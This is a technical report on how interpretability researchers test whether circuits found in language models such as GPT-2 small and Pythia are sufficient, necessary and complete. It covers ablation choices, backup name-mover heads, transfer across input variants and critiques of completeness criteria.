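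When a circuit is made of edges, a sufficiency test must also settle which of each component's edges to keep. Suppose a search selects one edge leading out of a head and rejects the head's other outgoing edges. A strict test keeps only the selected edge, while a looser test keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. Makou and colleagues say that most circuit studies use the looser test. In their Pythia models, it raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over the strict test. The looser test can therefore make the selected edges look sufficient when they can't do the task alone.

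This difficulty leads some researchers to use the word "sufficient" for another experiment. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". They run the model on the singular phrase but give the chosen components the activations they had on the plural phrase. If G is the model's preference for "is" over "are", measured as a difference in log probability, their score is

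sufficiency = (G(singular) − G(singular with plural activations)) / (G(singular) − G(plural))

A score of 1 means that swapping the components' activations changes the verb as much as swapping the noun does. Yao and colleagues chose this measure over keep-only faithfulness because what lies outside a circuit is hard to define, especially when the circuit is a single component.

Their experiment leaves the rest of the model running on the singular phrase. If the plural phrase is treated as the clean input, this is denoising, so a high score supports only the weaker kind of sufficiency described earlier. Yao and colleagues also use a low threshold when they track the neurons over training, looking for the smallest set that reaches 50% on both this measure and a measure of necessity.

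### Which inputs the claim covers

F is an average over a set of inputs, so it measures a circuit's faithfulness only on those inputs. Rai, Geva and Yao tested how far faithfulness extends to other inputs by rewriting IOI and three other tasks in several ways. For IOI, they changed the order of the names, used the passive voice, added a third person or a filler sentence, and replaced the names with labels such as "Person X". For each variant, they searched for a circuit on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of the model's edges, and scored the circuit on 200 new prompts from every variant.

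They use the normalised score given above, with the logit difference as F and an empty circuit whose components take their values from a counterfactual prompt. In the IOI counterfactual, a random name replaces the second "John". The score can fall below 0 or above 1, as 125 of their 817 values do, with extremes of −0.85 and 2.49. It can become unstable when the ablated model scores nearly as high as the full one, because the denominator is then close to zero.

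The table shows their GPT-2 small results for the two name orders. In the ABBA order, the sentence begins "When Mary and John went to the store", and in the BABA order it begins "When John and Mary went to the store". John gives the drink in both. EAP-IG is a refinement of the gradient method EAP, and E-Act measures the effect of each edge by ablating it directly.

| Search method | Circuit found on | Score on ABBA | Score on BABA |
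|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | ABBA | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| EAP-IG | BABA | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| E-Act | ABBA | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| E-Act | BABA | 0.93 | 0.94 |

With EAP-IG, the ABBA circuit scores 0.52 on BABA prompts, 0.33 below the circuit found on BABA itself, which scores 0.85. This comparison is fairer than the one with the ABBA circuit's score of 0.59 on ABBA, which comes from a different test set and has a different denominator. In the other direction, the BABA circuit does nearly as well on ABBA as ABBA's own circuit. E-Act gives the same asymmetry with more faithful circuits, so the asymmetry is not just an artefact of estimating effects from gradients.

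Rai, Geva and Yao count a transfer as failed only if the shortfall exceeds what resampling the test prompts could produce. They compared 21 pairs of IOI variants across three models (GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters). Both circuits transferred in three pairs, only one did in 14, and neither did in four. Transfer between names and letter labels failed in both directions in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on names scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letters' own circuit. The circuit found on letters scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit.

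Their margin for noise accounts for the choice of test prompts but not for variation in the search. Two searches on separate halves of the same variant gave circuits that shared only 58% of their combined edges, so a shortfall just above the margin may come from the search. Circuit size was also fixed, and a circuit that fails with 5% of the edges might succeed with 10%. The large shortfalls, like the one from ABBA to BABA, are better evidence of separate mechanisms than the count of failures, but they aren't proof. Rai, Geva and Yao acknowledge that when a circuit transfers in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other.

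The copying circuits of Makou and colleagues generally worked across frequency bands, so not every change of input matters. To check that their procedure could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these models, direct ablation showed that the rules used different components, and the circuits differed in both function and structure.

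Pooling the variants doesn't remove the problem. With E-Act, a circuit found on a mixture of both name orders scored 0.94 on the mixture and 0.95 on BABA, but only 0.57 on ABBA. The ABBA prompts evidently had little weight in the pooled score. A high average score therefore doesn't guarantee equal faithfulness on every subset of the prompts, although *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) holds that a circuit faithful on a whole distribution is equally faithful on any subset. That would be true of a circuit that matched the model on every prompt.

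A single circuit can also be faithful because it contains two mechanisms. In GPT-2 small, Rai, Geva and Yao used EAP-IG on IOI and on a task of continuing a repeated sequence of names. The IOI circuit scored 0.24 on the sequences, and the sequence circuit scored −0.47 on IOI, worse than the fully ablated model. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.63 on each, as good as the separate circuits. Of its edges, 39% occurred only in the IOI circuit, 32% only in the sequence circuit and 27% in both. Someone who saw only the two scores of 0.63 could easily mistake the mixed circuit for one mechanism that serves both tasks. The effect did not appear in two of the nine task pairs tested in larger models with the cruder EAP method.

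### What a keep-only test cannot show

A circuit can have a good keep-only score even if the model has other ways to do the task, as {A1, A2, A3} does in the toy network. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* uses the term circuit non-uniqueness for when two different circuits both match the model within the chosen tolerance. In the strong form, the two circuits share few edges. According to Rai, Geva and Yao, that paper shows that several circuits with little overlap can support the same task.

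A circuit might even pass the keep-only test with parts that the model does not normally rely on. Suppose a researcher replaced the three name movers in the IOI circuit with the backup name movers. The test would ablate the name movers, which are now outside the circuit, and this makes the backups start copying "Mary". The circuit could then score well, although the name movers do most of the copying in the intact model. A high score shows that the circuit can do the task under ablation, but the intact model may do it differently.

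Researchers therefore need evidence besides the score to tell which parts the model uses. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, tests six search algorithms on IOI in GPT-2 small. It compares the top 15 components from each search with 15 of the heads that Wang and colleagues had described. One algorithm, CD-T, chose 12 MLPs and three heads, none of them on the list. The paper concludes that faithfulness has to be interpreted alongside a measure of overlap, because faithfulness alone can't distinguish the known circuit from an equally faithful one made of different parts. Overlap with a list of heads is also an imperfect measure, because it doesn't count MLPs, which the IOI circuit needs to work.

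The keep-only test also does not show whether a circuit is necessary, because it never runs the model without the circuit. It does not favour smaller circuits either. The whole model is a sufficient circuit for everything it does, with a gap of exactly zero, and adding an irrelevant component to a sufficient circuit leaves it sufficient.

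## Necessity: the behaviour fails without the circuit

Claims of necessity are based on the removal test. Papers use "necessity" for three different claims, and each needs its own version of the test.

| Claim | What the researcher ablates | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Individual necessity: the behaviour needs this component | one component v | F(M \ {v}) with F(M) |
| Joint necessity: the behaviour needs the set | the whole circuit C | F(M \ C) with F(∅), the score of the fully ablated model |
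| Partial necessity: the behaviour needs this set more than an arbitrary one | C, then many random sets R | F(M \ C) with F(M \ R) |

A set can be jointly necessary when none of its members is individually necessary. For example, GPT-2 small can still do the IOI task without any one of its later MLPs, but it fails when all of them are removed. If ablating one component is enough to destroy the behaviour, almost any set that contains it will pass the test for joint necessity, no matter how many of the set's other components contribute nothing. A set C can be partially necessary even if removing it doesn't destroy the behaviour, for example if removing C halves the score and removing a random set lowers it by only a tenth.

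### The name mover ablation

Wang and colleagues had good evidence that GPT-2 small uses its three name mover heads. For each head in turn, they replaced what it sent to the output with its value on a sentence about three unrelated people, and the logit difference dropped sharply each time. The heads also attended to the right name, with an average attention probability of 0.59. To check that the heads copy what they attend to, they took the model's internal state at a name, just after the first MLP, and computed what each head would output if it attended only there. The name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

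They then ablated all three name movers at once to make sure they hadn't missed any others, since each class of heads in the circuit had several members. The logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4, though one would expect most of it to disappear without the main copying heads.

They repeated path patching on the model without its name movers to see what was still producing the answer, and found the eight backup name movers.

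The large effect in the first experiment is compatible with the small one in the second because the experiments measure different things. Path patching changes what a head sends to the output but stops other attention heads from responding, so it measures the head's direct contribution in the intact model. Ablation lets every later head recompute its output, so it measures how much worse the model performs once the rest of the network has adjusted. The name movers make a large direct contribution, but ablating them lowers performance only slightly. A small drop after ablation therefore shows that the model can perform well without a component, but the intact model may still use it.

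Two of the eight backups, heads 9.0 and 9.7, cannot have switched on in response to the ablation. They are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and in an earlier layer than 10.0, so they receive no input from any of the ablated heads. Their outputs must be the same before and after, and only the effect of those outputs can have changed, for instance because later MLPs or the final normalisation step process them differently. The 5% figure therefore probably reflects a mixture of heads that were already copying names and heads that started to do so after the ablation.

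Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network at each step so the network learns not to rely on any one of them. They did not test this and left open whether other behaviours have similar backups.

Other studies have found similar compensation. In their review of earlier work, Makou and colleagues describe the Hydra effect, reported by McGrath and colleagues in 2023, in which other attention heads increase their contribution after important ones are ablated. They also cite a 2024 study by Dutta and colleagues of step-by-step reasoning in Llama-2 7B, where several pathways write the answer at the same time. One takes it from the question, another from worked examples, and another from the reasoning the model has already written out. These alternatives are already running, so nothing has to switch on after an ablation.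 Both effects can hide the contribution of a single route, but only the first involves backup components in the strict sense.

### Removing whole circuits

Makou and colleagues also ran the removal test on their 75 copying circuits. They gave every edge in a circuit the value it has on a prompt without the repetition, left the other edges alone, and counted how often the model's top prediction was still the right token. Accuracy was zero for 69 of the circuits and at most 0.44%, or one prompt in 225, for the other six. The four larger models, when intact, were right at least 92.9% of the time.

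The result is more informative for some models than others. In Pythia-70m, the smallest, the circuits contain about 31% of all edges, and the intact model's accuracy was as low as 30% on rare tokens, so the test removed a large part of a model whose accuracy had less room to fall. In Pythia-1.4b, the circuits contain only 2.8% of the edges, and removing them still stopped the copying.

Accuracy also measures only whether the right token ranks first in the vocabulary, so a drop to second place counts the same as a drop to last. An accuracy of zero shows that the model no longer copies, but the remaining edges might still carry some information about the answer.

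The test also does not single out one circuit. In Pythia-1.4b, pairs of circuits that ACDC found in separate searches on the same frequency band shared, on average, only 38.5% of their combined edges, yet removing either circuit stopped the copying. The circuits shared the core of the mechanism, in which previous token heads feed induction heads. The circuits for every frequency condition contained between 85% and 100% of that core. Losing it presumably causes most of the damage. If so, the test provides little information about each circuit's remaining edges.

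*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* shows how much smaller a necessary set can be than a sufficient one. The task uses pairs of prompts such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for a thing or an event. To ablate an edge, the researchers run the first prompt and give the edge its value from the second. A faithfulness of 1 means the model's preference is the same as in a normal run on the first prompt, and 0 means it is the same as in a normal run on the second.

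| Model | Edges needed to reach 85% faithfulness | Faithfulness after ablating the top 20 edges | Faithfulness after ablating the most damaging other 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.014 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.031 | 0.741 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.056 | 0.696 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.015 | 0.583 |

The last column comes from a control in which the researchers divided the edges ranked 21 to 200 into consecutive groups of 20 and also drew 100 random sets of 20 from the same range. None of these groups or sets did nearly as much damage as the top 20.

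In Llama, ablating 20 edges abolishes a preference that takes 16,806 edges to restore. These numbers are consistent because removing a few essential edges can break a mechanism that also needs many others to work. The size of a necessary set is therefore a poor guide to the size of the mechanism. The researchers describe the 20 edges as a necessary core within a large, distributed circuit, but someone who ran only the removal test might conclude that these models handle animacy in 20 edges. The 20 edges were also ablated together, so the result doesn't show that each one matters.

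The researchers also repeated their search for a backup circuit after removing only the core, and found none with a faithfulness above 0.057. This adds less evidence than it seems to, because a working backup among the remaining edges would normally have kept the score away from zero in the earlier removal test. The second search could only reveal a backup whose effect was being cancelled out by other edges.

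### Circuits in sparse models

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) applies the same kind of test to models built to have small circuits. It trains transformers with most weights forced to zero, so that each component connects to few others, and then prunes a model to a minimal circuit for each of several simple tasks. On average, these circuits are about 16 times smaller than those the same pruning finds in ordinary, dense models that predict text about equally well.

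Pruning shows that the remaining circuit is sufficient. To test necessity, the researchers ablate the circuit's nodes, a tiny fraction of the total, and leave the rest of the network intact. They report that this severely impairs performance on the task. The result supports what this report calls joint necessity, but some individual nodes in the circuit could still be dispensable.

Sparse models may be well suited to necessity tests. Small, separate circuits are less likely to share parts with circuits for other tasks, so removing one should cause less damage unrelated to the behaviour under study.

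### Necessity as a percentage

Yao and colleagues treat necessity as a matter of degree. With G again as the model's log-probability preference for the right verb, they replace the chosen components with their average activations and compute

necessity = (G(intact) − G(ablated)) / G(intact)

A score of 100% means the preference has vanished, and 0% means the ablation left it unchanged. The final circuit in Pythia-1b consists of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ablating it reduces G from 3.48 to 0.76, which gives a necessity of 78%.

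The intact model gives the right verb odds of about 32 to 1, and the ablated model about 2 to 1. The ablated model still gives the right form a higher probability on average, so measuring only accuracy could make the circuit look much less necessary than the 78% figure does. Accuracy can also overstate necessity, as in the copying circuits, where it can fall to zero while some of the signal survives.

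Yao and colleagues also ablated the same head together with whole MLP layers (1 to 12 at the subject, 14 and 15 at the last word), which contain about 6,000 times as many neurons as the circuit. This raised necessity only from 78% to 83%. The circuit therefore accounts for nearly all of the effect of ablating that part of the model, but some of the preference survives outside it. Yao and colleagues point to a second attention head and to neurons at the preposition, which also carry information about number.

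The head alone has a necessity of 67%. Ten of the 18 neurons act before the head and send their signal through it, so ablating the head also blocks their contribution. The remaining 11 points therefore do not measure how much the 18 neurons contribute. Necessity scores of components on the same path overlap and cannot be added up.

### Independence and partial necessity

Shi and colleagues propose two statistical tests of necessity and apply them to the same circuits as their sufficiency test. The stricter one, the independence test, is based on the idea that a model without its circuit should retain no information about the task. They score the full model and the model without the circuit on each input. The null hypothesis is that the two scores are statistically independent across inputs.

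The test measures the association with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which can detect curved relationships as well as straight-line ones. It then shuffles the full model's scores among the inputs many times and counts how often the shuffled data show a stronger association than the real data. If this rarely happens, the test rejects independence, indicating that the remainder still has some of the relevant information. A circuit passes if the test does not reject independence.

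The partial necessity test compares removing the circuit with removing random sets of edges of the same size. Shi and colleagues draw these sets either from the edges outside the circuit or from the whole model. Removing one set is worse than removing another if it leaves the model's scores further from the full model's scores, by the squared-difference measure used in the sufficiency test. The circuit passes if the data show that, more than 90% of the time, removing it is worse than removing a random set.

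| Circuit | Independence test (p-value) | Worse to remove than random edges from outside the circuit | Worse to remove than random edges from the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | passes (0.669) | yes | yes |
| IOI | fails (0.01) | yes | yes |
| Greater-than | fails (0.000) | yes | yes |
| Docstring | fails (0.01) | yes | no |

The two synthetic circuits pass the independence test, as they should. Of the other four, only the induction circuit passes. Its dataset had 40 text sequences, which may be too few to reveal a weak association, so the circuit may have passed only for lack of data, as can also happen in the equivalence test.

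A failure is also hard to interpret, because the test measures association, not the level of performance. A remainder that scores close to zero on every prompt will fail if the small variations in its score track the full model's, which might happen because some prompts are harder than others. A remainder that did the task perfectly, with the same high score on every prompt, would pass, because a constant is independent of everything. The independence test therefore works best alongside the plain removal score, F(M \ C).

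Partial necessity is a weaker requirement, and all four circuits pass the easier version of its test. Passing shows that a circuit's edges matter more than edges outside it. The second version is harder to pass because it compares the circuit with a random set of edges from the whole model, which may include some of the circuit's own edges. This could explain why the docstring circuit fails it, since that circuit comes from a small model, where such overlap is more likely.

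### More damage than removing everything

Shi and colleagues then enlarged the random sets to see how much of the model they had to remove to do as much damage as removing the circuit. For the IOI and greater-than circuits, no size was enough, and even removing the whole model did less damage than removing the circuit alone.

This pattern appeared when they replaced the values of ablated edges with values from a changed prompt, their usual ablation for these two circuits. When they set the ablated edges to zero instead, the pattern disappeared, and larger random sets gradually caught up with the circuit.

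The replacement values help explain how this is possible. If every edge carries its value from the changed prompt, the model produces its normal output on that prompt. On the greater-than task, the changed prompt has a war starting in a year that ends in 01, so almost any later year in the century is a plausible end. If the original war started in 1517, most of those years also come after 1517, and the fully ablated model still gets a fairly good score. Removing only the circuit mixes values from the two prompts, and the resulting output can score worse than the model's normal output on either prompt.

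On IOI, the heads outside the circuit may also explain why removing the circuit can count as more damaging than removing the whole model. In the measurements on pairs of heads described earlier, those heads lowered the logit difference by 1.08 when they ran without the circuit. Suppose the full model scores 3.56 and the fully ablated model scores 0, since neither Mary nor John appears in the changed prompt. The model without its circuit would then score −1.08 and give "John" the higher logit. Its squared distance from the full model would be about 21.5, compared with about 12.7 for the fully ablated model. This arithmetic is only illustrative, because those measurements ablated heads, while Shi and colleagues ablated edges.

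Yao and colleagues' head shows a milder version of the same effect. They found a single direction in its 256-dimensional output that encodes the subject's grammatical number. Ablating only that direction gives a necessity of 70.9%, slightly more than the 67% for the whole head. Ablating the other 255 dimensions gives −4.5%. The preference for the right verb grew a little, so the rest of the head had been slightly reducing that preference.

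If removing everything does less damage than removing the circuit, the amount of damage cannot measure how much of the mechanism the circuit contains. Part of the damage comes from how the remaining components behave in an unusual state. A less complete circuit can therefore look more necessary. For example, if a researcher leaves the negative name movers out of the IOI circuit, those heads keep running in the removal test and, other things being equal, may push the score down further.

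Shi and colleagues conclude that removal scores alone are not enough to judge a circuit, particularly with this kind of ablation. Reporting F(∅) next to F(M \ C) would at least show whether the score has fallen below that of a model with every component ablated. Repeating the test with a second kind of ablation would show how much the result depends on the replacement value.

### Damage to other tasks

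A component may be necessary for a behaviour because everything the model does depends on it. When Yao and colleagues chose which layers to ablate for comparison, they left out the first MLP at the subject because ablating it was "globally destructive". They think this MLP may build the representation of number that the circuit then moves. The damage alone doesn't establish whether it does, because ablating an MLP that prepares every word for the rest of the network would have the same effect.

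One of the highest-scoring edges in the animacy circuits runs from the input to the first MLP. Giving that edge its value from the other prompt makes the MLP process "blinded" instead of "examined". The model's preference should then change, but so should its answer to any other question that depends on the verb. The edge may be necessary for animacy only because the model has to read the verb.

Comparisons with random edges do not solve this. They control for how much of the network the researcher removes, but a random set will usually miss the few components that every task relies on. Removing a "circuit" consisting of only the first MLP could do more damage than removing almost any random set of the same size, on almost any task. The animacy study compared its core with many other sets of edges, but all on the same task.

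The test also needs a control task, which the model should still be able to do without the circuit if the circuit is specific to the behaviour. If C is the circuit and F′ is the score on the control task, F(M \ C) should be far below F(M), while F′(M \ C) should stay close to F′(M). The control should resemble the original task in everything except the step attributed to the circuit. For IOI, the control could be a sentence with only one name, where the model must still produce a name but doesn't have to choose between names. For agreement, it could be predicting a word that depends on the noun's meaning and not on whether the noun is singular or plural.

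Such a check is important with the usual IOI score, the logit difference between the two names. A difference of zero may mean that the model has lost the information about which name is right, or that it has stopped producing sensible text and ranks both names equally low. Checking whether it still ranks names above other words would help to distinguish these cases. Unlike zero ablation, Wang and colleagues' ablation reduces the risk of the second case, because its averages preserve the grammar of the sentence.

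A circuit may be necessary for the original task even if removing it also harms the control task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. For example, the induction heads in the IOI circuit also continue repeated text, so ablating them should harm both tasks. The harm to continuing repeated text would show that these heads do more than choose between names, but the IOI task may still need them.

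## Completeness: nothing the model uses is missing

Nobody can ablate a component they haven't identified, so a test for missing parts has to work with the parts already on the list. Wang and colleagues do this by ablating the same set K in the circuit and the full model. The incompleteness score

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small for every subset K of C.

### Two parallel circuits

Wang and colleagues explain the criterion with a model that contains two identical chains of components, C1 and C2. The model combines their outputs with an OR, so either chain can do the task alone. Suppose the score is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and a researcher has found only C1.

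| K | Circuit, F(C1 \ K) | Model, F(M \ K) | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| one component of C1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| all of C1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The circuit looks perfect in the keep-only test (first row). Ablating a single component of C1 breaks the whole chain, so the circuit stops working, while the full model keeps working through C2. The researcher can make this comparison without knowing that C2 exists, because K contains only components of C1.

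When K is ablated in both the model and the circuit, the only difference between them is that the model also runs the components outside C. The incompleteness score therefore measures what those components contribute once K is gone. A backup component may contribute only when particular components are ablated, so the criterion covers every K.

If the researcher adds C2, the circuit becomes the whole model and the gap is zero for every K. The whole model is complete for any behaviour, so completeness, like sufficiency, doesn't favour small circuits.

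Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce two perfectly redundant modules. They consider redundancy more likely when a researcher studies only a narrow part of what a model does. For example, two heads that do different things in ordinary text could do the same thing in IOI sentences.

### Searching for K in the IOI circuit

The 26 heads have 2^26 (about 67 million) subsets, and testing each one requires running both the circuit and the model on many sentences. Wang and colleagues tested a small selection.

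They drew ten random subsets, which contain 13 heads on average, and found only small incompleteness scores. They also ablated whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers or all the S-inhibition heads, and again found small scores. Removing a class deprives the circuit of a key function, but the full model might still do well if it had substitute heads that the circuit left out.

Ablating the three name movers gives an idea of what counts as a small gap between the circuit and the model. The ablation lowered the model's score by 5%, or about 0.18. In an appendix to the paper, the same ablation lowered the circuit's score by 0.51, from 2.62 to 2.11. The main text gives the intact circuit a score of 3.10, so only the size of the fall is comparable. The circuit began 0.46 below the model and lost about 0.33 more than the model did, which puts the gap after ablation at roughly 0.8. The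 gap would have been much larger without the eight backup name movers, which can take over in the circuit as they do in the model.

Wang and colleagues also used a greedy search, adding one head at a time, to find sets with high incompleteness scores. The highest score was 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference of 3.56. (The circuit's keep-only score is also 87% of the model's, but it measures something different.) A gap of 3.09 could arise, for example, if either the circuit or the model lost almost all of its preference for "Mary" while the other kept it.

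The paper lists four of the sets that the search found.

| Heads in K | Classes |
|---|---|
| 9.6, 9.9, 5.5, 5.8, 2.2 | two name movers, two induction heads, one previous token head |
| 9.9, 10.7, 11.10, 8.6, 5.8, 4.11 | one name mover, both negative name movers, one S-inhibition head, one induction head, one previous token head |
| 10.7, 5.5, 2.2, 4.11 | one negative name mover, one induction head, both previous token heads |
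| 9.9, 10.7, 11.10, 11.2, 3.0, 5.8, 2.2 | one name mover, both negative name movers, one backup name mover, one duplicate token head, one induction head, one previous token head |

Wang and colleagues found it difficult to say how the circuit is incomplete, because the sets mix heads from different classes, and they left the question to future work. All four sets include at least one induction head and one previous token head, which together form one of the circuit's two routes for detecting the repeated name. The model may have other heads that detect the repetition when this route is damaged, but four sets are too few to establish that. One could check by ablating one of these sets in the model and using path patching to see which heads then contribute most to the answer. Wang and colleagues used the same method to find the backup name movers.

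The paper also describes the search inconsistently. According to the main text, the search chooses heads to maximise the incompleteness score. But the algorithm in the appendix draws ten candidate heads at each step and adds the one whose ablation changes the circuit's own score the most, without reference to the model. It uses the incompleteness score only at the end, to select the highest-scoring sets from ten runs. If Wang and colleagues ran the algorithm as printed, a search that directly maximised the incompleteness score might find sets with larger gaps. Either way, the largest possible gap is at least 3.09.

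### What the IOI results established

The 26-head circuit is incomplete by Wang and colleagues' own definition, because the definition covers every K and one counterexample is enough to violate it. They acknowledge that the circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests".

The small scores for random sets are weak evidence against this. If one subset in a thousand had a large gap, there would be about 67,000 such subsets, but ten random draws would include none of them 99% of the time. Rai and colleagues describe Wang and colleagues' method as a comparison under random ablations. They omit the greedy search, so the test they describe is one that the IOI circuit passes.

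The full circuit looks better when compared with the 13-head naive circuit, which fails even the easier tests. When random sets or whole classes of heads are ablated, the model scores much higher than the naive circuit, as expected, since that circuit has no backup name movers. The 13 additional heads in the full circuit therefore fix a real omission. But both circuits have similarly large incompleteness scores when the sets are chosen greedily. The additional heads do not improve the worst cases the search could find, although such cases might still be rarer in the full circuit.

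A low score for a particular K can also be misleading, because components outside the circuit may help in some states and do harm in others. As described earlier, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the heads outside the IOI circuit help when it is intact and do harm when it is removed. For some K in between, the two effects could cancel and give a score near zero, even though the heads outside the circuit are active.

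### Objections to the criterion

In a critique of Wang and colleagues' criteria on the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván argue that the formula for completeness doesn't always match its description in words, which is that the circuit contains everything the model uses.

One of their examples is a network with a backup node. Node A does one half of the task, and either B1 or B2 can do the other half. B1 normally suppresses B2, but B2 takes over when B1 is ablated. The table gives their score for each circuit and the resulting gaps. The last column shows how much ablating K can change the gap from its value when K is empty.

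| Circuit C | F(C) | Gap for an empty K | Largest gap for any K | Largest change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B1, B2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, B2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B1, B2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the full set {A, B1, B2} is complete. Niels and Iván's table also lists the empty circuit as complete, but this holds only if K must be smaller than C. Wang and colleagues allow K to equal C, so the empty circuit has to match the full model, which it doesn't.

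Niels and Iván object that completeness includes faithfulness as a special case, because the gap for an empty K is the faithfulness gap. Five of the seven incomplete circuits in the table already fail when K is empty. Ablating K reveals a problem that the keep-only test misses in only the other two, {A, B1} and {A, B2}. Niels and Iván would prefer criteria that measure separate things, since a poor incompleteness score may only mean that the circuit is unfaithful.

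Subtracting the initial gap, as in the last column, would separate the two but make matters worse, because {A}, {B1, B2} and the empty circuit would all count as complete. Niels and Iván probably mean something like this when they mention a "relative" version of completeness that counts clearly incomplete circuits as complete. It seems better to keep Wang and colleagues' definition and report the gap for an empty K separately, so readers can see how much of the score comes from poor faithfulness.

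Niels and Iván also object that the test only removes components, when one might expect a test of completeness to show whether adding something would improve the circuit. They are partly right. In the table, ablating B1 shows that {A, B1} lacks something, but it doesn't identify B2. To identify B2, a researcher has to ablate B1 and then add candidate components. The ablation is necessary because adding B2 to the intact circuit leaves the score at 1, whereas adding it after ablating B1 raises the score from 0.5 to 1.

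In their most surprising example, removing a node makes a circuit complete. Node A does the task perfectly, and of two other nodes, one always outputs +1 and the other −1. The network adds all three outputs, so the constants cancel. With zero ablation, the circuit {A, +1} has nothing to cancel the +1, so it gives the wrong output, scores 0 and is incomplete. Removing the +1 node leaves {A}, which scores 1 and is complete.

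In a sense {A, +1} does lack something, because adding the −1 node would also repair it. The formula detects a difference between the circuit and the model, but not whether the circuit has too little or too much. The example also depends on the ablation method. Mean ablation would leave each constant at its usual value, so {A, +1} would do the task as well as {A}. A milder form of the problem would remain if the two nodes' outputs varied across inputs and the variations cancelled.

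### Whether an unused backup belongs in the circuit

Wang and colleagues' definition requires a complete circuit to include every backup. Niels and Iván call this a design decision that one can argue for or against.

The argument against including B2 is that it does nothing while B1 is working. The network normally produces its answer using A and B1, and listing B2 alongside them suggests that it also takes part. A circuit with many backups could describe the model's response to damage better than its ordinary operation.

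The case for including backups is that researchers want to use circuits to predict what happens when a model changes. If a developer removes B1 to stop a behaviour, a circuit that omits B2 wrongly predicts that the behaviour will stop. Further training can also bring a backup into regular use. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained GPT-2 small further on IOI sentences and looked for the circuit again at several stages. After three passes through the data, backup head 10.10 behaved like a regular name mover, and its direct contribution to the answer had risen from 0.4 to 1.8.

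That head already contributed 0.4 at the start, and Wang and colleagues had classed it among the four backups that most resembled name movers. Chhabra and colleagues also trained the model on the same task, so their result doesn't show that backups generally become active. But it suggests that the difference between a backup and a working part can be one of degree, as with heads 9.0 and 9.7, which were active before anyone ablated the name movers.

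A circuit can serve both purposes if researchers include the backup heads and label them as backups, as Wang and colleagues did with their eight. The label matters most when a backup contributes nothing in the intact model. Without the label, a reader can't tell whether "the model uses these heads" describes normal operation or a response to ablation.

### Other meanings of completeness

Other papers use "completeness" to mean different things. Chen and colleagues call a circuit complete if the model fails without it, as does *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024). *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) calls a circuit complete if it includes every relevant parameter. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to diagrams called attribution graphs, where it means the share of influence that does not come from unexplained errors.

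| What "complete" means | Best score | Does it reveal a missing backup? |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit and the model stay close after any ablation within the circuit | 0 | yes, if the search finds the right K |
| The model fails without the circuit | 0, if normalised | only if the backup works without the circuit |
| The circuit includes every relevant parameter | no practical score | yes, by definition |
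| Little of the graph's influence comes from errors | 1 | not if the backup is inactive |

A completeness score of 0 can therefore be perfect in one paper and the worst possible in another. Rai and colleagues' survey cites both Wang and colleagues and Marks and colleagues for the idea that a circuit contains every component the model uses, which adds to the confusion because the two papers test for it differently.

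### Failure after the circuit's removal

Chen and colleagues use the removal test because earlier papers had warned that testing too few sets K gives unreliable results. The removal test needs no search over sets because it checks only the case K = C, which is joint necessity.

Marks and colleagues apply the normalised faithfulness formula to everything outside the circuit:

completeness = (F(M \ C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

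*RelP* (2025), which tests another method of finding circuits, uses the same convention, so an ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

The circuit {A1, A3, A4} in the toy network gets a perfect 0 on this scale, although it scores only 1 out of 2 on its own. The test can't detect that A2 is missing, because ablating A1 already switches off the AND gate. The circuit fails Wang and colleagues' criterion, because the gap is already 1 when K is empty.

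Something similar probably happens in a real model. Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M matches verbs to subjects. Their circuits consist of features, which are directions in the model's activations identified by a separate network called a sparse autoencoder. They found that ablating only a few of a circuit's nodes eliminated the model's performance.

They then examined a circuit of 86 nodes for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", kept small so that people could label every node. On its own, this circuit recovers only 0.21 of the model's performance, but if a few nodes are enough to pass the removal test, it probably passes too.

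Running the keep-only test too would expose a circuit like this, but even the two tests together can miss a backup. Take a network with the output

S AND (N OR B)

where S detects which name to copy, N copies it, and B is a backup for N. The circuit {S, N} scores 1 alone, the same as the full network. Ablating it leaves only B, which can't do anything without S, so the score falls to 0. The circuit is sufficient and jointly necessary, but it lacks B. Only an intermediate choice of K reveals this. With K = {N}, the circuit scores 0 and the network still scores 1.

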